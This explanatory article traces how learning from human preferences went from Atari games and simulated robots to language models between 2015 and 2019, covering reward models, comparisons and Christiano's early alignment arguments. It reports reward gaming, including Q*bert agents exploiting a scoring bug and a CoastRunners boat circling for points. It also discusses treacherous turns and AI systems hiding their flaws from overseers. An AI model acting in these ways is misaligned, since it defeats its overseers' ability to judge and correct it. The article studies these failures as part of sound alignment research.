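# From Atari to text: how learning from human preferences moved to language models, 2017–2019

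## Reinforcement learning, reward models and language models: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways the network predicts people will judge favorably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the method up to modern neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do backflips. According to the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022 the method was central to the accepted way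 of turning a raw language model into a useful one.

A technique for steering a robot's joints can also improve written summaries, partly because a program that writes one word at a time has the same formal structure as a program that plays a game one move at a time. The other reason is how language models were learning to write between 2017 and 2019.

### Policies, rewards and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's behavior to increase its reward.

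In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops a small creature around a pyramid of blocks. Each block changes color when the creature lands on it, and the aim is to change them all without falling off the side or running into an enemy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set up Q\*bert and six other games in the form that later work on human feedback adopted. At each step, the agent received the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to gray, and no information about the game's inner workings. It then picked one of the legal joystick actions, which numbered between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The reward was the change in the game score.

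An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. In this line of work the policy is a neural network. Because that network is more or less the whole agent, researchers often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, according to OpenAI's teaching text *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*. Many policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random, so the same screen can lead to different actions. On a given screen, hopping left might have a probability of 70 percent and hopping right 20 percent, and learning changes these probabilities.

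An episode is one complete run of the task, here one game of Q\*bert. A trajectory is the record of that run, listing each screen and the move that followed it, in order. (Many authors treat "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms.) Training aims to maximize the total reward over the whole trajectory, which is harder than earning the next point because a move may earn points only thousands of steps later. Most game-playing setups also discount future rewards slightly. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, a point one hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of a point now.

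Q\*bert is a control task, in which an agent acts step by step in a simulated environment. The 2017 robot tasks are also control tasks, run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, where an action sets the forces at the robot's joints.

### How a score can go up while the play goes wrong

A game score is a stand-in for playing well, but a player can sometimes raise it without playing well. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Q\*bert players to maximize the score and then watched them play. One player gathered some points at the start and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, the kill brought enough points to win back the lost life, and the player did this over and over. Another player finished the first level and began hopping about, seemingly at random, which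 set off a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million. The trick was unreliable, and 22 of 30 test runs with the same network ended with a low score. These players were trained with evolution strategies, a technique that randomly perturbs a network's parameters and combines the best-scoring variants, rather than with reinforcement learning. The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning because both techniques push toward whatever the score measures.

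OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in reinforcement learning, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock down the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

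Rewarding completion could fix the problem in either game, but a fix like this is often unavailable outside games. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. A programmer can write a function that approximates the goal, and the robot will then learn to maximize that function.

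### Reward models and comparisons

People who cannot write down a goal can often still judge whether an attempt meets it. There are two direct ways for a person to teach a machine such a goal. The person can demonstrate the task for the machine to copy, but that fails when nobody can perform it, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. The person can also give the agent its rewards directly, but the reinforcement learning systems of 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would take far too much of the person's time.

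A reward model is a neural network that learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict how highly people would rate an output or a stretch of behavior. Once trained, it can supply rewards itself, so people don't have to judge everything the agent does. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

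The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person looks at two or more options and says which is best. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found the same with text, and in their synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. It is less clear whether comparisons also make for better training when human inconsistency is set aside. When Christiano and colleagues replaced people with a program that knew the true reward, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

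A comparison contains no number, and the agent needs one. The bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's outputs for options A and B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If the reward model gives options A and B equal rewards, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer A. That chance rises to 73 percent if A's reward is one point higher and 88 percent if it is two points higher. Chess rating systems use the gap between two players' ratings in the same way to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and researchers rescale the outputs to whatever range suits the learning algorithm.

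A reward model is still a stand-in for what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors much as the Q\*bert player exploited the bug. On Atari, researchers can detect this because the game has a true score, which they can hide from the agent during training and check afterwards. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives this as a reason for using the games. A summary of a news article has no such score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, regard this change of domain as the main risk in learning preferences for language models. The optimization methods come from control theory, where success has a clear meaning, and they stay much the same when applied to language, where the values at stake are vaguer.

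### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

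A language model already fits the definition of a policy. The prompt is the situation, each token is an action, and the finished text is the outcome.

| | Q\*bert | Summarizing a post |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | the last four screen images | the post and the summary so far |
| Action | a joystick move | the next token |
| End of the episode | the game is over | the policy produces an end-of-text token |
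| Reward | the change in score, at any step | one number for the finished summary |

Treating text generation as reinforcement learning predates the work on human feedback for text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a text generator as an agent that chooses words as its actions and receives a reward at the end of the sequence. Their rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, which automatically count how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text written by a person. Both are hand-written rewards, like the one that caused the trouble in CoastRunners. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cite several studies in which ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgments of summaries. They kept the word-by-word framing but replaced the formula with a reward model.

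Two differences from the game matter later. The first is that text has hardly any environment. In Q\*bert the enemies move by themselves, so the next screen depends on more than the player's last hop. When a language model writes, each step only adds to the text, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the policy wrote. Lambert's textbook therefore treats the entire response as a single action with a single reward, which the field calls a bandit problem. Stiennon and colleagues instead count each token as a step. The two descriptions agree in practice because the reward model scores only complete summaries and there is no discounting.

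The other difference is the number of things the policy can do. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. Even 10-word sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary allow 10^40 different sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. A Q\*bert player that moves at random will land on some blocks and score some points, so it can start learning, but a policy that picks words at random will practically never write a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a network that had already learned to predict words, and every later system in this history did something similar.

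### Pretraining and two kinds of fine-tuning

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, typically from the web and books. The text needs no human labels because it already contains the right answer at every position. The model picks up grammar, facts and styles, but it responds to a prompt by continuing it. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

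Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the objective is still to predict tokens, but the data is a smaller set of chosen examples, such as posts paired with summaries that people wrote. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in the human-written text.

Stiennon and colleagues list problems with using this objective to train a model to write good summaries. It treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, and it rewards the model for imitating the bad examples in the dataset along with the good ones. Ranzato and colleagues had found another weakness. During training the model always continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, so a small early error can lead to text unlike any it was trained on, where it makes more errors.

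In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model writes its own text. A reward function or reward model gives each finished text a single score, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No one has to supply a correct answer, so the model can in principle learn to write better than its examples, but what it learns depends on that score. The stages also build on one another, and Ziegler and colleagues ran all three in sequence for some of their experiments with GPT-2.

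### KL divergence

A policy trained to maximize a reward model's score can drift into odd text that happens to score highly because the reward model's training data contained nothing like it. To control this drift, researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution differs from another. For language models, they sample text from the new model, divide the probability the new model gives each sample by the probability the old model gives it, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

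Suppose that after the words "The film was" a pretrained model gives "good" and "bad" 50 percent each, and that after fine-tuning the split is 90 to 10. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the new model always wrote a word to which the old one gave a chance of one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8, so a penalty on it strongly discourages text that the old model would almost never have produced. The order of the models matters, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.51, so the common term "KL distance" is imprecise.

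A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. A change to the policy then increases the total reward only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

### Main steps, 2015–2022

- **November 2015:** Ranzato and colleagues trained text generators by reinforcement learning on automatic overlap scores.
- **June 2017:** Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players and simulated robots from human comparisons.
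- **2018:** OpenAI released GPT-1, its first pretrained language model in the GPT series.
- **November 2018:** A follow-up on Atari combined comparisons with demonstrations by human experts.
- **2019:** OpenAI released GPT-2.
- **September 2019:** Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 from human comparisons.
- **September 2020:** Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries with larger models of the GPT-3 type.
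- **2022:** OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and released ChatGPT.

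## 2015–2016: The case for training AI on human judgments

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots, began writing about training AI on human judgments in 2015, when he was at the University of California, Berkeley. He was interested in alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want, and was thinking of systems far more capable than one that plays Atari games. He called the problem "AI control" at the time. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he wrote with a grant from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had about forty posts by February 2016. Many also appeared on Arbital, a website where other alignment researchers argued with him in the comments.

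### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano set out the premises of prosaic alignment, the project of aligning advanced AI on the assumption that people will build it by scaling up existing techniques. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of what human minds can do. Christiano defined "prosaic" AGI as AGI that can replicate human behavior but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works.

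His case started from the premise that prosaic AGI might happen, and he put the chance above 10 percent. He pointed out that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think.

Christiano's next premise was that developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to get a prosaic system past human ability, because other methods would need new ideas to go that far. But reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate. Profit is easy to calculate, but nobody knew how to calculate what a company's shareholders or the public actually wanted. A company run entirely by AI, with profit as the reward, might make cheaper products than its human competitors, but it might also be better at extortion and at influencing governments. The shareholders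 would benefit for as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward signal, and the public would be fairly safe for as long as the law could restrain it. If the company became capable enough, neither the shareholders nor the law could control it.

Developers could agree to keep such systems weak or closely supervised. Christiano doubted that such an agreement would last, because anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else. If this argument is right, someone has to find an objective that is practical to train on and tracks what people want.

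He argued against waiting for the technology to arrive before working on alignment. If the right alignment method depends on an unknown detail of the AI's design, with four equally likely possibilities, a researcher who prepares for all four does at most four times the work of one who knows the answer. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research would matter about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and existing techniques were most likely to matter if AI arrived early.

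### Approval in place of a goal

This argument implies a need for a trainable objective but doesn't specify one. Christiano proposed human evaluation as a candidate. People rate the system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. He thought this was the simplest kind of strategy that might plausibly work.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a version of the idea with a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a that maximizes E[R(a)], where R(a) is Hugh's considered rating and the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about it.

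A goal-directed chess program can play winning moves that its owner doesn't understand, but Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good, so his play is limited by the weaker of the two. Christiano's answer was that most of the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with help from computers and assistants, without Hugh having to do that work. Hugh could also rate very small steps, such as which chess positions to examine next, and billions of well-judged steps could together produce much better play than Hugh's own.

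The main attraction of such a system was that its overseer would soon notice its failures. If Hugh, the human, rates carelessly, Arthur, the AI, does careless work, and Hugh soon sees it. By contrast, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, since its owner would otherwise correct it.

The rating scale still matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the better choice and a 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposed a scale that reflects how bad each mistake is. If Hugh gave, say, −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, −1 for needless caution and 0 for a correct choice, driving would average −10 and waiting about −1, so Arthur would wait.

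Arthur also has to learn what Hugh approves of. Christiano considered systems that could understand a description of Hugh's approval in ordinary language, and systems that could learn only from examples of his ratings, as a reward model does. Christiano thought the second approach was promising, but he was less comfortable with it and would not have used it where the stakes were high. The 2017 agents also differed from Arthur because they maximized total predicted reward over a trajectory, rather than the rating of each action. A language model that receives one score for a finished text is closer to Arthur, if the whole text counts as the action.

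### The alternative of writing values down

A designer could instead try to define what is good in advance, precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda that Christiano co-wrote with researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford, shows how hard this is for even a small part of what people want. For example, an office-cleaning robot should avoid damaging things that nobody thought to mention. The designer might penalize every change to the room since the robot started work, but the robot would then resist changes from any source, including the people who work there. A better rule might compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. The penalty also depends on how the designer represents the room, since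 a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

Christiano preferred to let people reject plans with large side effects, so that the system would learn to avoid them. He defended this approach in an exchange on Arbital with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. Christiano argued that an AI told to paint all the cars pink would treat the order as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, together with evidence about everything else the user cares about. He also argued that hand-written rules had a poor record compared with learning, and that a vague philosophical question becomes a precise technical one once it corresponds to earning more reward in some environment. Because future researchers would have better learning algorithms, he thought current researchers should look for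 problems that learning could not handle.

He wanted to assume as little as possible about how the learning would work. In the Arbital article *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he proposed relying only on the ability to train systems on specific tasks where people can give feedback on performance. He warned against assuming that progress in unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, would make AI control much easier. The text experiments of 2019 depended on such progress, in the form of pretraining.

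### What a human judge might miss

Christiano expected simple versions of human evaluation to run into problems, perhaps fatal ones. One reason is that a person rating an economic policy or a large piece of software may approve of something harmful because the harm is hard to see. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives conditions to aim for, under which evaluation could still work. The AI would have to explain its choices nearly as well as it makes them. A person helped by other AI systems would have to evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as her helpers. The operator would also have to ensure that no system could learn to undermine the evaluation. Debate and amplification, proposed later, were attempts to give human judges this kind of help from AI.

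The other difficulty is what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well and earns excellent ratings while people can correct it, then turns against them once they cannot. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano compared the underlying problem to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced, yet humans do not reliably maximize their number of descendants. Similarly, an agent selected because people approved of it in tests need not seek their approval elsewhere. He associated this danger with searching for intelligent agents by their behavior alone, with little understanding of how they work, and thought it unlikely that anyone would build AI that way. That was probably too hopeful, since training a neural network end to end on a reward, as in the 2017 and 2019 experiments, comes fairly close to such a search.

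Christiano later said that in those years he was unsure when the problems would become fatal. He thought it might happen only after AI had already transformed society, including alignment research. He also thought many of the possible remedies would require systems to learn from expensive human evaluations, so it was worth getting the basic method to work even if it would eventually need fixing.

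### Objections from Yudkowsky and MIRI

In another exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to separate the risk of using human judgments from the risk of predicting them. He considered a "genie", an AI that carries out short-term instructions and regularly consults a person, and assumed it was safe with that supervision. He then considered a modified genie that consults the person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of the person's answer. Christiano claimed that the modified genie could fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it made a wrong prediction. He added that the error would have to be obvious and bad, such as predicting that users would give orders leading to their own deaths. A reward model replaces human judgments with predictions in much the same way.

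Yudkowsky largely accepted the logic, but doubted that the predictions would be good enough. A prediction can be reasonable given the data and still be obviously wrong to a person. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of raising a vital objection in any given round. The most likely outcome of each round is no objection, so an AI that always predicts the most likely outcome never predicts one. Over 100 independent rounds, a real person would have a 63 percent chance of objecting at least once.

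Yudkowsky's more serious worry was that a powerful system optimizing for human approval might find an extreme proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano replied that misreading people would mostly cause ordinary errors and would rarely lead a system to pursue alien goals intelligently. He also thought approval could guide a system's internal reasoning, so that it would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Later experience partly supports Yudkowsky, since policies do find and exploit errors in reward models. The resulting summaries are odd rather than catastrophic, but they come from much weaker systems than the ones he worried about.

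MIRI's machine-learning agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) called for solutions that would apply to systems much more capable than those of the day and would not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Simple human evaluation has trouble meeting this standard, because if a rater can be fooled, the evaluation is reliable only until the system finds out how to fool them.

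Some at MIRI went further and thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, so safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence before anyone built AGI. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since the argument has to cover every approach anyone might try. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would also be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to coordinate on a different path. They disagreed partly because they had different standards of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of a later interview, he took MIRI's aim to be guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. His own aim was to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when humans built them.

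Christiano considered it an empirical question which alignment problems learning could solve. Yudkowsky feared that nobody could test the answer in time. If a simple learning system misbehaved, Christiano might expect greater predictive power to fix it, and Yudkowsky might reply that the world could end first. If a toy system did well, Yudkowsky might object that the test problems were too much like the training problems. He did not oppose trying both approaches in parallel. His worry about testing seems to be the critics' strongest point, and experiments on Atari games could do little to answer it.

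### The cost of asking people

Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought human evaluations were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. They therefore had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. Experiments could test whether the approach was practical. Researchers had been training agents from human ratings since at least 2011, though not at the scale of deep reinforcement learning.

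That is one man's recollection, but he also treated the cost as a serious obstacle at the time. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains why this cost is worse than the ordinary cost of labeling data. Once people have labeled a set of photographs, any number of image classifiers can train on it. Feedback on a system's own behavior is much harder to reuse, because behavior differs between systems and changes as a system is trained further.

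Christiano's example was already a language task: answering questions. Training a system to copy answers written by people would have the usual weaknesses of imitation, and would also push it to guess at common-sense facts that the people knew but it did not. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this but needs a steady supply of new scores, so he proposed training what researchers now call a reward model alongside the system. He was unsure whether people should give scores or comparisons. Judges making comparisons could become stricter as the answers improved, whereas designers would have to keep adjusting a scale of scores. He wrote that the idea was simple, but he suspected that getting it to work well would be challenging.

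Amodei and colleagues described the same difficulty more generally and called it scalable oversight. The problem is ensuring that a system behaves safely when its designers can check the true objective only occasionally. For the cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can inspect the office that closely for every training example, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can do well on these by sweeping the mess under a rug. The robot should also throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray cellphone, and the designers can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

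Their suggested framework, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drew heavily on one of Christiano's essays. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on all of them. The crudest approach is to throw away the episodes without rewards, which makes learning very slow. A better one is to predict the missing rewards. The agent can also choose when to ask for its reward, for instance when an enemy ship explodes.

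Another option was to train the reward function in advance and then keep it fixed. Amodei and colleagues discussed this mainly as a defense against agents that interfere with their own reward. They warned that fixing the function rules out further learning, which might create other weaknesses.

They also proposed a sequence of experiments. The first would use very simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and reveal the reward on only a random 10 percent of episodes. The next would use Atari games, with the agent asking for a few carefully chosen rewards. If learning proved efficient enough, people could then supply the rewards themselves on a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors published experiments on Atari games and simulated robots in which people judged the agents' behavior.

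## 2017–2018: Learning from comparisons in Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues published their results in June 2017. Other researchers had already trained agents from human judgments, but only on small problems.

### Earlier work on small problems

Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) described TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, because the trainer has presumably already considered where an action will lead. In this respect it resembles Arthur, the AI in Christiano's approval-directed scheme. People without technical training taught TAMER agents two tasks, and Lambert counts TAMER among the first systems similar to modern RLHF.

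Other researchers used comparisons. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), had an agent present two short runs from the same starting point and ask which was closer to the desired behavior. In a task where an underpowered car had to build up speed to get out of a valley, 50 carefully chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an expert compared each new run, in full, with the best one so far. After about 15 runs, the agent did as well as one that had started with an expert demonstration, both on the car task and on a simulated cancer treatment where the agent set the drug dose. In both projects, a program stood in for the human expert.

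Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from Akrour and colleagues and their way of asking people for feedback from Wilson and colleagues, but applied them at a new scale. The earlier systems described behavior with a modest set of features and scored it with simple formulas. The 2017 agents had to control simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom or play Atari from the screen image, so the reward model had to be a neural network. Most of the people judging the agents were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Short clips also made each judgment quick. The team estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

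### Three processes at once

The method trains two neural networks together, the policy and the reward model, through three processes:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behavior and sends them to a person, who says which is better.
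3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run at the same time. The agent keeps playing while the person decides, and each update to the reward model changes the reward the agent is trained to maximize. The team therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots.

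The clips lasted between 1 and 2 seconds, and those from Atari games were 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The team told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, and to pick the clip in which "better things happen". It also told them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so being on a later level did not count in the agent's favor.

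The team also removed clues that could have taught the agent its task without human help. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. In the standard robot tasks, an episode may end when the robot falls over, which would reveal that falling is bad. The team replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

For each Atari game, the first 500 comparisons covered clips from an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to roughly half its initial level by 5 million frames. Training requires a decent reward model from the start, but also new labels as the agent improves and reaches situations that the early clips never showed. Collecting labels on the current policy's behavior throughout training is called online data collection. In offline data collection, all the labels are gathered before training begins, on clips from the starting policy.

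### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each step, but people compare whole clips. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If clips A and B have totals of 3 and 2, the probability P that a person prefers A is

P = exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2)] = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4),

or 73 percent.

This leaves out careless mistakes. According to the formula, a person almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large, but people press the wrong key at about the same rate however obvious the answer is. The team therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of those would favor A by luck, so the adjusted probability is

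P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05,

which lowers 0.73 to 0.71.

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P′(A) + μ(B) ln P′(B)].

The sum runs over all the stored comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person chose A and 1.23 if the person chose B, so an answer that the reward model rated less likely changes the model more. The adjustment for random answers also limits the effect of a single mistake. A wrong click on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would otherwise add about 10 to the loss, but with the adjustment no single answer can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.

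The reward model has to learn from many comparisons which moments make a clip better, because the comparisons don't label those moments. If people usually prefer Q\*bert clips in which a block changes color, the model can fit those choices by giving a high reward to the steps where that happens.

Adding up rewards assumes that people judge a clip by the good and bad things that happen in it, regardless of when they happen, but people don't always judge this way. For example, if an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching an exit, a two-step clip of it walking toward the exit and a two-step clip of it walking away both total −2. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would prefer the one where the agent approaches the exit. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a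 similar pair of clips to make this point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes predicting choices from regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available, which fits a set of real human choices better than summed reward does. Summed reward is simpler to work with, and it was still the most common assumption when *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) appeared.

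### Choosing which clips to show

The system trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs to reward the policy. To choose which clips to ask about, it normally drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. A person's answer should be more informative when the models predict a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance that the person will prefer clip A than when all three predict 70 percent.

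Choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed was one of the weaker parts of the method. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The 2018 follow-up dropped it because it brought no improvement and slowed down updates to the reward model. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the Pong and Enduro results in a public code repository, *learning from human preferences*, also got better results with random clips in early experiments. He wondered whether the models disagree most about strange situations, so that the person sees too few ordinary ones. Researchers have kept looking for better ways to choose questions, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still calls data collection a critical bottleneck.

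### Results on robots and games

The team compared learning from human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and with learning from synthetic labels, which a program produced by checking which clip earned more true reward. They did only one run per task with human labels but averaged three or five runs for the alternatives, so small differences may be luck.

On eight MuJoCo robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to reinforcement learning on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The team guessed that this was because the reward model gives credit for behavior that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a robot called Ant, where they were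 clearly better. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright, which helped it learn to move.

The Atari games were harder. People provided 5,500 labels for each of seven games, and these usually worked about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the game's score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents with synthetic labels improved a lot but never matched those trained on the score.

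Q\*bert was the clearest failure. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human labels it never beat the first level. The team suggested that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, including Q\*bert and Breakout.

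In Enduro, a racing game about overtaking, the agent trained on human labels did better, by contrast, than the A2C agent trained on the real score. An agent that steers at random seldom passes a car, so the score gave A2C few rewards to learn from. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward passing, which gave the agent trained on their labels more to learn from. The gap was partly due to a weakness of A2C, since deep Q-network (DQN) agents trained on the score did about as well as the agent trained on human labels.

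Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question. The team estimated that 5,000 labels required about five hours of labor, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Since labor already cost about as much as computing, they argued that further reducing the number of questions would bring diminishing returns. The objection that human evaluation was too expensive therefore largely fails for these tasks. However, these costs are for a single run, and a person can judge two seconds of Pong almost instantly. Leike and colleagues still thought that the number of comparisons would have to fall for real-world problems.

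### Teaching behavior that has no score

The method is meant to teach tasks for which nobody has a score. In the team's best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took one of the researchers less than an hour. The robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

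Agents learned two other behaviors in the same way. A two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars rather than pass them. It stayed level for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

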